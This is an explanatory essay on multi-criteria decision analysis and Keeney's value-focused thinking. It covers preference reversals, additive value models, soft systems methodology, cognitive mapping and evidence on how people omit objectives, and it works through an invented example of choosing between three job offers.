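# Value-Focused Thinking and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis: Helping People Work Out Their Tradeoffs

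## Why stated preferences depend on how they are asked, and the model analysts use

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several objectives when no option is best on all of them. A hospital buying a scanner and a person picking a job both have to judge how much of one good thing to give up for more of another. For the stage before that comparison, the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed value-focused thinking, in which people state their objectives first and then look for options. People more commonly start with the options at hand and ask which is best, which he called alternative-focused thinking.

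The decision maker is the person or group whose choice it is and whose values the analysis should express. The analyst is the specialist who structures the problem, asks the questions and builds the model. When a group decides, a facilitator, who is sometimes also the analyst, runs the meetings and tries not to take sides on the content.

The field took its modern form in 1976, when Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which set out the mathematics of preferences over several objectives and the interviews for eliciting them. The interviews are demanding, and in the same decade the psychologist Ward Edwards offered a simpler method. People rate each option directly on each objective and rate how important each objective is, and an option's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the importance of that objective. In 1992, Keeney's *Value-Focused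 Thinking* shifted attention from scoring options to working out what people want.

An invented example illustrates the methods. A woman has three job offers, and she cares about salary, evenings at home and how much she will learn. She scores learning from 0 to 4 on a scale with a short description for each number.

| | Salary | Evening hours at home per week | Learning (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
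| Job A | $90,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Job B | $75,000 | 16 | 3 |
| Job C | $80,000 | 14 | 1 |

No offer beats another on every count. To go further, she has to say, for example, how much salary she would give up for two more evening hours a week, and she may well never have thought about it.

### Preferences formed while answering

Standard theories of rational choice assume that a person already has preferences before anyone asks about them. She should therefore rank two jobs the same way whether an analyst asks her to choose between them or to put a price on each. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed experiments going back to 1968 in which it fails. He concluded that people often build a preference while answering, especially when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar, as with jobs, careers, homes and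 surgical treatments. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference.

In the classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94. The students first marked which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

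Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, since students reported about equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them.

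Those bets were imaginary, but in a later version 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times and heard a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. Six still reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it, if necessary by explaining how their answers could cost them money. In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, the student had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, yet his final prices were 400 for the first and 550 for the second. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred, buy that back for 400 and repeat the cycle, gaining 150 points each time. Of the eleven, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and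 three only after they had heard about this "money pump". Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

The effect is hard to eliminate. Slovic describes a repeat of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the long shot. He also recounts a series of attempts by economists to get rid of these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed their experiment to address thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and still found many reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person weighing three job offers answers once, without feedback or penalties.

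Slovic, working with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, found that only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. In the other 90%, the method of asking had changed the answer, most often because people overpriced the long shot. Their explanation is that a question that asks for an answer in dollars draws attention to whatever else is in dollars, here the size of the prize. When they replaced the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which still leaves many for other causes to explain.

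One of those causes, which bears directly on tradeoffs, is that people give more weight to the objective they consider most important when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In an experiment by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, if evenings matter most to the woman with the job offers, she will probably favour B more when choosing between A and B than when saying what salary would make the two jobs equally attractive. Both questions are reasonable, and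 analysts use both.

### How much is there beforehand

Not everyone accepts that people make up their preferences on the spot. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated this view by using experiments designed to produce the largest effects, and that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone tests them. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree with him, while granting that construction plays a major role in real decisions. They point out that losses can loom larger than gains only for someone who already experiences them as losses, so many of the famous effects presuppose some stable underlying preference. On their account, people have broad dispositions, such as a wish for faster computing, and translate them into a preference for one processor over another at the moment of choice.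 They concede that it is currently hard to test whether a given choice came from a disposition or from the surroundings.

Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* that the two sides agreed on much of this, since theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. They also found Simonson's notion of "inherent" preferences unclear. That criticism seems fair. If no observation can distinguish an inherent preference from a constructed one, it is more useful to ask when preferences become stable.

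Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, used unpleasant noises to study how preferences form, because nobody had prior tastes in them. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. Some of the 84 students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between pairs, either with one option plainly better or with a real tradeoff between them. Preferences developed and stabilized fastest in the students who had faced real tradeoffs. This is encouraging for a method that consists largely of making people face tradeoffs, but a stable preference is not necessarily a wise one, and results from annoying sounds in a laboratory may not apply to decisions such as choosing a career.

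Asking about a preference can also have a lasting effect on it. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, treat a preference as something a person assembles from what comes to mind, neither fixed nor built from nothing each time. They cite a study in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised actual purchases by about a third, months later. On this view, it may be impossible to ask about a preference without changing it.

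If the woman is forming her tradeoff between salary and evenings during the interview, the analyst is helping to form it, not just trying to uncover it without distortion. Slovic notes that he and two colleagues, criticising surveys that ask people to put a price on nature, recommended the methods of multi-objective analysis because they break a vague question into parts and make the construction deliberate. He also discusses a worry the philosopher Douglas MacLean had about doctors and patients. An adviser who helps construct someone's preferences should do so consciously and without dominating, but MacLean had no simple rule for how. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, wanted a "building code" for such work.

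People now bring AI assistants choices like the three job offers. To help with such a choice, or to act on someone's behalf, an assistant has to find out or guess which tradeoffs that person would accept. Its questions can shape the answers just as an analyst's can, and no trained analyst is there to notice.

### The additive value model

MCDA methods use the answers differently. Value and utility models in the tradition of Keeney and Raiffa turn them into a single score for each option. In pairwise comparison methods, the best known of which is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, the decision maker compares objectives two at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other. The method then derives weights from all the ratios. Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy began in France in the 1960s with ELECTRE, compare options in pairs instead of giving each a total score.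 They check whether enough objectives favour one option over the other and none counts too strongly against it, and they can leave two options incomparable.

The usual form in the first family, and the one that fits the job example, is the additive value model:

V = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + ... + wₙ·vₙ

Each term belongs to one attribute, the scale on which the analyst measures an objective, such as dollars of salary. The function v converts each level on that scale to a value between 0 (the worst level under consideration) and 1 (the best). It need not be a straight line. For example, going from 10 evening hours to 12 may be worth more to her than going from 14 to 16. The weights w are positive and sum to 1. Since v runs from 0 to 1, each weight equals the gain in V when its attribute alone moves from its worst level to its best, which is the idea behind swing weights.

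For jobs A and C the model comes down to a comparison of three differences:

V(A) − V(C) = w₁·[v₁($90,000) − v₁($80,000)] − w₂·[v₂(14) − v₂(10)] + w₃·[v₃(2) − v₃(1)]

She should prefer A exactly when the extra $10,000 and the extra point of learning are together worth more to her than the four evening hours she would lose.

The formula also helps identify which parts of a preference people construct when asked. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who judged apartments both by choosing between them and by rating them. Preferences reversed between the two tasks, but a model in which only the weights or the strategy changed, and the underlying values stayed the same, could account for the reversals. If that holds more widely, the w's depend more than the v's on how people are asked.

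The analyst can add up the scores only if her preferences meet a condition called preferential independence, which means that the rate at which she would trade any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, the salary she would give up to go from 10 evening hours to 14 must be the same in a job that scores 1 for learning as in one that scores 3. If there are three or more attributes, this holds for every pair, and technical conditions such as continuity are met, some additive formula ranks the options as she does. With only two attributes, the analyst needs a further condition. For the size of a difference in V to measure how strongly she prefers one option to another, the gain from 10 hours to 14 must also feel equally large to her whatever the salary.

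The condition does not hold for everyone. Suppose she wants free evenings mainly to study, and would study only if the job were teaching her something. Then an evening hour is worth more to her when the job teaches her more, and no set of weights will represent her preferences. An analyst who discovers this usually redefines the objectives so that they no longer overlap, or uses a formula with an extra term for the interaction between them.

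So far every outcome has been certain. A value function describes preferences among sure things, while a utility function describes preferences among gambles, and the two can differ for the same person. She may feel that each extra $1,000 is worth as much as the last, which makes her value function for salary a straight line, and still take a sure $80,000 over an even chance of $70,000 or $90,000. Her utility function is then curved, because it includes her attitude to risk. Analysts assess the utility function by asking about gambles, and compare risky options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

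An additive utility function also needs a stricter condition. Consider two coin tosses with learning held fixed. The first gives her either $90,000 with 10 evening hours or $75,000 with 16. The second gives either $90,000 with 16 hours or $75,000 with 10. Each salary and each number of hours has a probability of one half in both tosses, so an additive utility function must rate them equal. Many people would rather avoid the second, which could leave them with both the lower salary and fewer evening hours. Keeney and Raiffa worked out a multiplicative form for such preferences. Her three job offers are firm, so a value function is enough for her.

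## Agreeing on what the problem is before measuring anything

An analyst needs a list of options and a list of attributes to build an additive model. The woman with three job offers can draw up both lists herself, but a company or a government often cannot, because its members disagree about what the problem is. Whoever writes the lists then settles that disagreement without discussing it.

Peter Checkland, a systems researcher at Lancaster University, ran into this difficulty with Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked his group how to improve the project. As systems engineers normally do, the group asked what the system was and what its objectives were, and it assumed that this was an engineering project. In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland (2000) looks back and thinks a political reading would have been just as defensible.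 On the day the two countries signed the agreement, the British government made known that it expected to join the European Community within a year, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, later made the aircraft a test of Britain's sincerity. Scoring designs on cost and speed would have helped the engineers but been of little use to the ministers.

### Soft systems methodology

Checkland's group began its projects in 1969 and gradually replaced the engineering approach with what he called soft systems methodology. His 1981 book described it in seven stages. He later reduced these to four activities (finding out, modelling, debating and acting), because the seven stages looked like a fixed procedure and practitioners had come to use the methodology more flexibly.

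The work starts with interviews and a drawing, called a rich picture, that shows who is involved, what they do, how they depend on one another and what they argue about. The researchers then show it to the people in it and ask what is wrong with it. Checkland's group drew such a tangled picture of the dealings between a British health authority and a hospital that it became known as "the briar patch". In a second round of interviews, staff could still correct it and say what they thought the main issues were.

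At this stage the researchers also choose whom to treat as an owner of the problem, which can include people who don't feel they have one. When the group helped a community centre in a run-down part of Liverpool, it counted the city's social services department as a possible owner, although nobody in the department had yet seen its relationship with the centre as a problem.

*Combining qualitative and quantitative operational research methods to inform quality improvement*, a study of care for infants undergoing cardiac intervention, illustrates the next steps. Its rich picture showed how much health professionals' priorities and constraints differed between organisations. For each worldview, the researchers wrote a root definition, a short statement of what the service is for from that point of view. They used the mnemonic CATWOE to check that nothing was missing.

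| Element | Meaning | In the infant study |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those who benefit or suffer | Infants undergoing cardiac intervention |
| Actors | Those who do the work | Health professionals |
| Transformation | What changes, and from what state to what state | The clinical content of the service |
| Worldview | The belief that makes the work worth doing | Different in each definition |
| Owners | Those who could stop it | National specialist commissioning |
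| Environmental constraints | What everyone has to take as given | Shortage of staff time |

The output of the transformation must be the input in a changed state. Beginners get this wrong when they write that a need for food becomes food. The correct output is the need for food, now met. Checkland recommends the form "do P by Q in order to contribute to achieving R", which makes the writer state what is done, how and why.

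One service may need several definitions, as two invented examples show. A surgeon might describe a system to repair hearts, by operating at the right time, so that more infants survive. A nurse near the family's home might describe a system to keep a fragile infant well, by spotting warning signs early, so that the parents can cope. The infants and funders are the same in both, but someone who measured only what matters in the surgeon's definition would miss most of the nurse's work.

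The researchers build a conceptual model from each definition. This is a diagram of the activities that the definition logically requires, with arrows showing which depend on which. Checkland suggests spending about twenty minutes on it and including about seven activities, plus a few more for monitoring whether the system produces its output, wastes resources and serves its wider aim. The diagram leaves out how the organisation works now, and people who run the real system find it hard to leave this out. A distribution manager who tries to model "a system to distribute products" will tend to draw his own department.

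The group then compares the model with reality, usually by filling in a chart of questions about each activity, such as whether anyone does it and how. In one petrochemical company, Checkland's group modelled a system for innovating. Some of the activities in the model were happening in research, production and marketing, and others weren't happening anywhere. No existing department matched the model, so the managers had to discuss something that none of them was in charge of.

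The participants then debate which changes are desirable in light of the models and feasible for them, given their history and culture. Checkland looks for an accommodation, a course of action that people with different aims can all live with, and does not expect consensus. At a publishing and printing company where the publishers and printers had very different cultures, the study ended with a new procedure for deciding where to print each job and a new unit to run that procedure.

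### Cognitive mapping

Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann's technique, cognitive mapping, starts from one person's account of a problem. It draws on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people make sense of the world in order to predict it and act in it. In *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, Ackermann, Eden and Cropper demonstrate the technique on an interview about where to put offices in the York and Humberside region of England.

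The mapper breaks the account into phrases of at most ten or twelve words, keeping the speaker's language. Many phrases mean little until the mapper knows what the speaker is contrasting them with, so the mapper asks "rather than what?" The first concept in the example becomes "centralise our service at Leeds rather than open local offices". If the speaker had answered "rather than contract it out", the same opening words would have described a different choice.

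Arrows then connect the concepts. An arrow means "may lead to" and runs from a means to an end. Simplified, and written from the side of local offices, the map includes these links:

| Concept | May lead to |
|---|---|
| Follow current management initiatives | Greater delegation of authority |
| Greater delegation of authority | Open local offices |
| Lower office prices in Hull and Sheffield | Open local offices |
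| Open local offices | Local representation |
| Local representation | A better level of service |
| Open local offices | Higher administration costs |
| Too much decentralisation | Less uniform treatment of clients |

Goals go at the top of the page, strategic directions below them and detailed options at the bottom. A goal is anything the speaker treats as good in itself, and mappers often recognise one by the speaker's emphatic tone. The interviewer extends the map by laddering. Systems Thinking Alliance's *Cognitive mapping* describes laddering up as finding out why an issue matters and laddering down as drawing out the explanations for an assertion. For example, asking why local representation matters leads up to better service, and asking how to get that representation leads down to local offices. Laddering up moves from means objectives towards fundamental ones.

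The mapper contributes more to the map than its arrows show. The speaker said that management initiatives pointed towards delegation, without connecting this to the offices, but the mappers decided it was an argument for local offices. They also inferred the goal of low administration costs from a remark about running costs. Their map lists Harrogate among the places with cheaper offices, although the speaker named only Hull and Sheffield. Ackermann and colleagues say that no account has a definitive map and that different mappers will produce different ones. They recommend showing the map to the speaker, who can correct it.

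In a group, the mapper interviews each person separately and in confidence. In *Strategic options development and analysis (SODA)*, Gass and Harris (2001) describe how the facilitators then merge the individual maps into a single strategic map for a workshop. If two people have raised the same idea, the merged map shows it once, with both sets of reasons attached. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)* adds that the group map can show where people agree and disagree, and that two facilitators run the process, one attending mainly to content and the other to how the meeting goes. The ideas appear without names, so a junior employee's suggestion is more likely to be considered. The facilitator's neutrality is important here too, because somebody has to decide when two phrases mean the same thing.

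### The argument over starting with numbers

Checkland objects to starting with objectives mainly because people seldom share any. His example is the European Community's farm policy. The founding treaty gave it three equally important objectives: to raise productivity, to safeguard farm jobs and to give consumers the best possible service. Progress on any one comes at the expense of the other two. People may also only appear to agree. Managers may all say that a new product is failing and that this is a problem, while some privately hope it fails so that they get its budget.

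People also find out what they want partly by acting. The speaker in the Leeds example did not know how much local offices would endanger uniform treatment, and thought that experience in other towns might help. Opening one office might well change how much the organisation cares about uniformity. Checkland therefore describes his methodology as a cycle, in which each change alters the situation and the inquiry can start again. Even people with settled goals tend not to begin with them. Ackermann and colleagues observe that interviewees usually mention their goals only later in the conversation.

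These critics can also cite the experiments on constructed preferences. If people build their answers when asked, a group will supply weights for a badly framed problem as readily as for a well-framed one, and nobody will be able to tell from the weights that the framing was bad.

Analysts who quantify reply that vague language hides tradeoffs. Ackermann and colleagues themselves call goals "motherhood and apple-pie" statements, and nobody at a meeting about the Leeds office will oppose better service or lower costs. The map has arrows leading to both but doesn't show how much of one is worth how much of the other. The speaker said running costs would probably be the most important factor in the decision, but on the map they are one box among a dozen. The farm policy has the same gap on a larger scale. Every year's budget sets some rate of exchange between farm jobs and food prices, and ministers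 can avoid defending that rate by never stating it.

This reply is convincing once the parties agree on the options and what is at stake. Refusing to use numbers then mostly protects whoever benefits from the current balance. The reply is much weaker before they agree. For example, precise weights on cost and speed would not have helped anyone decide whether to judge Concorde as an aircraft or as a diplomatic gesture.

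### From a map to a value tree

Some analysts therefore do both in sequence. In *Integrated support from problem structuring through to alternative evaluation* (1997), Valerie Belton, Fran Ackermann and Ian Shepherd point out that work on multi-criteria methods has generally started from well-defined problems, with the options and criteria already specified, and that such problems are rare in practice. They combined COPE, the software for Eden's maps, with V·I·S·A, a program for scoring options on several criteria.

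Converting the Leeds map into a value tree turns the goals at the top (service, administration costs, uniform treatment) into branches, and the choice between Leeds and local offices supplies the options. The tree leaves out local representation, which matters only because it improves service, so scoring it separately would count the same benefit twice. Running costs and administration costs overlap, so one has to include the other. The speaker's uncertainty about the risk to uniform treatment doesn't fit in the tree and is something to investigate before scoring or express as a probability. The tree also omits the reasons behind the goals, so the map is worth keeping in case someone disputes a weight.

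Analysts can also combine qualitative methods with each other. In *Messing about in transformations*, Georgiou (2012) uses cognitive maps to enrich the early, fact-finding stage of soft systems methodology. Georgiou notes that the contrasting poles of a concept match the before and after states of one of Checkland's transformations.

### Evidence that any of this improves decisions

Most of the evidence consists of case reports, often by the people who ran the project. In *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods* (2013), Midgley, Cavana and colleagues reviewed the literature on this family of methods and on participative methods generally. They found that researchers mostly justified their claims by their own reflections, and very few compared one method with another. In the largest comparison they cite, Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford examined 239 cases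 of public participation and found that intensive processes such as mediation workshops did better than public meetings on a wide range of outcomes. That is mildly encouraging for mapping and soft systems work, which are also intensive, but Beierle and Cayford did not examine them as a category.

Checkland's approach is best documented in health care. Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020), in *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, found 49 published studies, 43 of them case studies. Twenty used the methodology to understand a problem and propose improvements, and only five reported putting improvements into practice. Participation was also more limited than Checkland's principles suggest. Only 14 studies involved patients, relatives or their representatives. In 22, the researchers did the modelling themselves, with the people concerned serving as informants.

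Researchers reported good results from the five implemented projects, but the evidence that the methodology caused them is weak. In one critical care unit, the share of patients discharged alive with stable vital signs rose from 93.8% to 99.5%. Staff there had also adopted mindfulness and a set of principles from high-reliability organisations, so the contribution of the soft systems work is unknown. Another project modelled how a multidisciplinary team should function. Three years later the team had adopted at least part of the model and was working better, but the researchers said they could not establish that their work was the cause.

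Checkland argued in 1972 that nobody could settle whether a problem-structuring method works. A user who reports success might have done even better by improvising, and a user who reports failure may have been incompetent. This is true of any single project, just as any single patient might have recovered without the drug. But researchers can still compare many groups, some using the method and some not.

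That comparison is hard to make in practice. Midgley and colleagues accept laboratory experiments for technical questions, such as whether software captures more of what participants say than a flip chart does, but doubt that they reveal much about conflict, since volunteers do not have to live with what they decide. In the field, it is hard to find two disputes similar enough to compare, and some researchers consider it unethical to use a community with a real problem as a control. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, argue for stricter tests, because the circumstances of each case may bias the many success stories from workshops where groups build a model together. Theirs is the better argument, since an organisation that pays for several days of workshops is probably already inclined to change.

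### Signs that a group should stay qualitative

In *Re-energising the way we manage change in healthcare*, Augustsson and her colleagues suggest that soft systems methodology may suit situations where the problem is hard to define, people disagree about the objective of a change, or earlier attempts at improvement have failed. A facilitator can test for the first two fairly easily by asking each member to write down privately what is supposed to change and who could stop it. If members describe different changes, any weights the group agrees on will mean different things to different members.

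Laddering can also show that a group has no common list of objectives to weigh, as when "open local offices" is one person's goal, at the top of one map, and another person's option, near the bottom of the other. The group also lacks a common list when the most heated topic on a map has no arrows connecting it to anything else. Ackermann and colleagues treat such isolated ideas as clues to the speaker's thinking and advise asking why they are isolated.

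Sometimes people cannot speak freely. Checkland's group tries to find out what gives someone influence in an organisation, such as expertise, a particular job or being good company. He warns that many groups lack the confidence to discuss this openly. If a manager asks such a group for weights in a meeting, the members will probably give the ones they think the manager wants. It is better to start with confidential interviews and an anonymous map.

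## Listing objectives and separating ends from means

Once the people involved agree on what they are deciding, they can list what they want from the decision. People commonly leave out much of what matters to them, and they commonly mix things they want for their own sake with things that only help them get those things. Keeney designed his procedure to deal with both problems.

### From a wish list to two diagrams

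In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers that shares its title with his 1992 book, Keeney sets out four steps for identifying objectives. First, a person writes a wish list of everything she hopes to achieve. Most people think they have finished within 15 minutes, and Keeney tells them they definitely have not. Second, she tries to double the length of the list. Third, she uses prompts, such as asking what is good or bad about a real or hypothetical option, or going through likely consequences, existing goals and constraints, an organisation's mission statement, and general categories such as cost or health. Finally, she asks why she cares about each item, what she means by it and whether it is part of something more general.

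Each item is written as a verb and an object, so "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer". In a group, members should write separate lists before comparing them, because people who hear each other's ideas first tend to stay close to those ideas.

Asking "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, like laddering up in cognitive mapping. Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Following authorised safety procedures matters because it helps to ensure good construction, and good construction matters because it reduces accidents. Having fewer accidents means fewer deaths and less environmental damage. It also keeps the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. Avoiding deaths and damage, cutting costs and raising revenue are the fundamental objectives in this decision, and everything earlier in the chain is a means objective.

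Asking "What do you mean by that?" breaks an end into its parts. For the pipeline, health and safety covers the risks of injury, illness and death to workers and the public, during construction and afterwards.

The analyst records the answers in two diagrams. The fundamental objectives hierarchy is a tree in which each lower objective is part of the one above it. In the means-ends network, an arrow shows that achieving one objective helps achieve another. A single means can have arrows to several ends, as reducing accidents does to safety and cost. Someone who draws only a tree has to put accidents under safety, cost, or both, and will then score them there.

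Asking why an objective matters can go on indefinitely. The woman with three job offers wants good pay so that she can live comfortably, and she wants to live comfortably because it is part of a good life. But a good life depends on much besides her job, so that answer doesn't help her compare offers. She does better to stop at the last answer that depends mostly on which job she takes. That point varies from person to person. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that some people want to learn only as a means to a possible pay rise, while others enjoy the knowledge itself, which makes learning an end for them.

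Keeney asks for nine properties in a finished set of fundamental objectives.

| Property | What it requires | In the job example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Each objective is a basic reason for caring about the decision | Evenings at home, but not a short commute |
| Controllable | The objectives cover only consequences that this choice affects | Pay, but not a good life |
| Complete | Together they cover every basic consequence | She adds "live near my sister" if the jobs differ on it and she cares |
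| Measurable | Someone can define how far an option achieves each one | Learning needs a scale with clear steps |
| Operational | The analyst can get the information with the time and effort available | She can ask future colleagues when they go home |
| Decomposable | She can judge one objective without reference to the others | This fails if evenings matter only when the job teaches her something |
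| Nonredundant | No consequence counts twice | Evenings or commuting time, but not both |
| Concise | The list is as short as the analysis allows | Three objectives, if the others barely differ between jobs |
| Understandable | Other people can follow it | Her partner can see why one job comes out ahead |

It is hard to make a list of objectives both complete and concise, but a short list for scoring can be drawn from a long one. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) describes an imagined decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help people think of options and only five enter the formal comparison. A means objective that isn't scored can therefore still be worth writing down.

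### How a means objective counts a concern twice

Suppose the woman lists good pay, evenings at home, learning, a short commute and a good title. When asked why she wants a short commute, she says it would get her home earlier. She wants the title because it would help her negotiate better pay. Both are means to something already on the list, so she removes them and keeps pay, evenings at home and learning.

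To check that nothing is lost, she can ask whether she would still prefer the shorter commute if two jobs got her home at the same hour. If she would, perhaps because she hates driving, then avoiding the drive is also an end and should stay on the list under that name. The salaries in her table are starting salaries, so if she expects the title to raise her pay later, the pay column should include that.

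A means objective left in the list can distort the comparison of jobs. For illustration, we use the additive model and give every objective the same weight and a straight-line value function. We also assume that commuting accounts for all the differences in evening hours, so each job gets the same value on commuting as on evening hours.

| | Pay | Evenings | Learning | Score on these three | Commute | Score on all four |
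|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Job B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Job C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

On three objectives, A beats C comfortably. With the commute added, C overtakes A, although the jobs are the same and she has not changed her mind about anything. Time at home now carries half the total weight instead of a third, under two names. Once the evening hours are in the model, the right weight for the commute is zero. In practice few people would give it zero, because a short commute sounds like a perfectly good thing to want. (Splitting a genuine objective into parts can also raise its total weight, even when nothing overlaps.)

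### Values first or options first

The woman's situation is typical of what Keeney calls alternative-focused thinking, since other people defined all three of her options. Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* tells a similar story about John, a student in Wisconsin who gets three offers from campus interviews and two likely ones from home, and weighs up the five in his head. Keeney then lets him start again, and this time John decides that he wants to learn particular skills, find out whether business school is for him, improve his chances of admission and live somewhere different, ideally a big city by the sea. He works out which jobs would give him these things, including jobs at firms that never visited his campus, and tries to turn the best into offers.

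Keeney predicts that John, an illustrative character, will end up with something at least as good as before and probably much better, though he admits that the extra searching has drawbacks. The idea is sound, because a choice can be no better than the best option considered. It therefore makes sense to ask how each objective could be better met. The woman might ask employer A to let her work from home twice a week, or ask B for more money, and neither possibility appears in a table of three fixed offers.

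Thinking about values can also show that people are comparing options by the wrong criteria. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney says that people developing air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked those affected what matters to them, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs.

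Value-focused thinking differs less from the usual alternative-focused thinking than the names imply. Keeney accepts going back and forth between values and options, provided values come first, and one of his prompts for listing objectives is to ask what is wrong with an option. This answers part of Checkland's objection that people discover what they want partly by acting, but it does not help someone who would have to live with an option for a while before knowing what was wrong with it.

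Experiments on whether it helps to consider objectives before options have had mixed results. In *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, León (1999) had two groups structure objectives for the same problem, one with each approach, with 14 independent assessments per group. Selart and Johansen, in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, report that the value-focused approach covered more aspects of the problem and produced more options, and more varied ones. The experiment is better evidence about objectives than about options, because León's stated aim was to compare objectives.

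Selart and Johansen ran their own test on 65 human resources staff at a large Swedish organisation. Each had 40 minutes to write down as many ways as possible to save the organisation about £1,500 in the coming year. Half, the value-focused group, also received a list of objectives and gains that a solution might bring. This group produced fewer ideas, about 12 each against 17, but the researchers rated its ideas as more innovative, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.4. They did not know which group had written each idea when they rated it.

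This is only a partial test of Keeney's method, because the staff received objectives instead of working out their own. The better ratings also call for some caution, because the value-focused ideas included improving leadership and expanding staff health programmes, which may be admirable but are odd answers to a request to save a small sum within a year.

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports more favourable results from five studies of decisions that mattered to the people making them. In one study, people came up with fewer than half of their own options, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as those they found. In the other four, using objectives as prompts raised both the number and the quality of the options. Keeney was testing his own method, but the results agree with the Swedish one on quality. They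 differ on quantity, perhaps because people with a personal stake in a decision work harder at an unfamiliar method than staff asked to trim a budget.

### How many objectives people leave out

Value-focused thinking and multi-criteria decision analysis both depend on people being able to say what they want. Bond and colleagues tested this ability in 2008 with business students. In each of three studies, students listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision, then ticked the relevant ones on a master list of about 30 possible objectives. Finally, they matched their own items to the ticked ones, which showed how many they had missed. One item could match several, so a student who had written something general got credit for the specific objectives it covered.

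In the first study, 62 students at a charity event imagined choosing a business school again, a decision they had all made fairly recently. They listed 7.4 objectives on average and later ticked 13.6 on a master list. They then ranked their ten most important objectives, four of which they had recognised only on the master list. 71% of the students had left at least one of their top five objectives off their own list, and 10% had left off the most important one.

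Students who have just seen how much they missed might overrate their own objectives to look competent, or overrate the others because the researchers seem interested in them. So in the second study, 70 executive students picked their top ten straight away but ranked them a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. The gaps grew, with 79% having missed one of their top five objectives and 35% having missed the most important.

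The third study involved 28 students who were facing a real decision, as they were looking for summer internships. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. About five days after ticking objectives on the master list, they rated each one from 1 to 9. The objectives they had listed themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised on the master list averaged 6.8.

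| | Business school, recent students | Business school, executives | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked only after seeing the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The week of thinking made little difference. If anything, the figures overstate how well the students did, because many matched their items generously. One student counted having colleagues from several cultures as a match for meeting senior managers.

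Bond and colleagues also describe interviews Keeney held in 1995 at Seagate Technology, a disc drive maker that was merging about a dozen software firms it had bought into a single company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the new company's objectives, prompting them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half. Nine mentioned sustaining growth, and one mentioned being a good corporate citizen. The managers then agreed that the combined list was what the company wanted.

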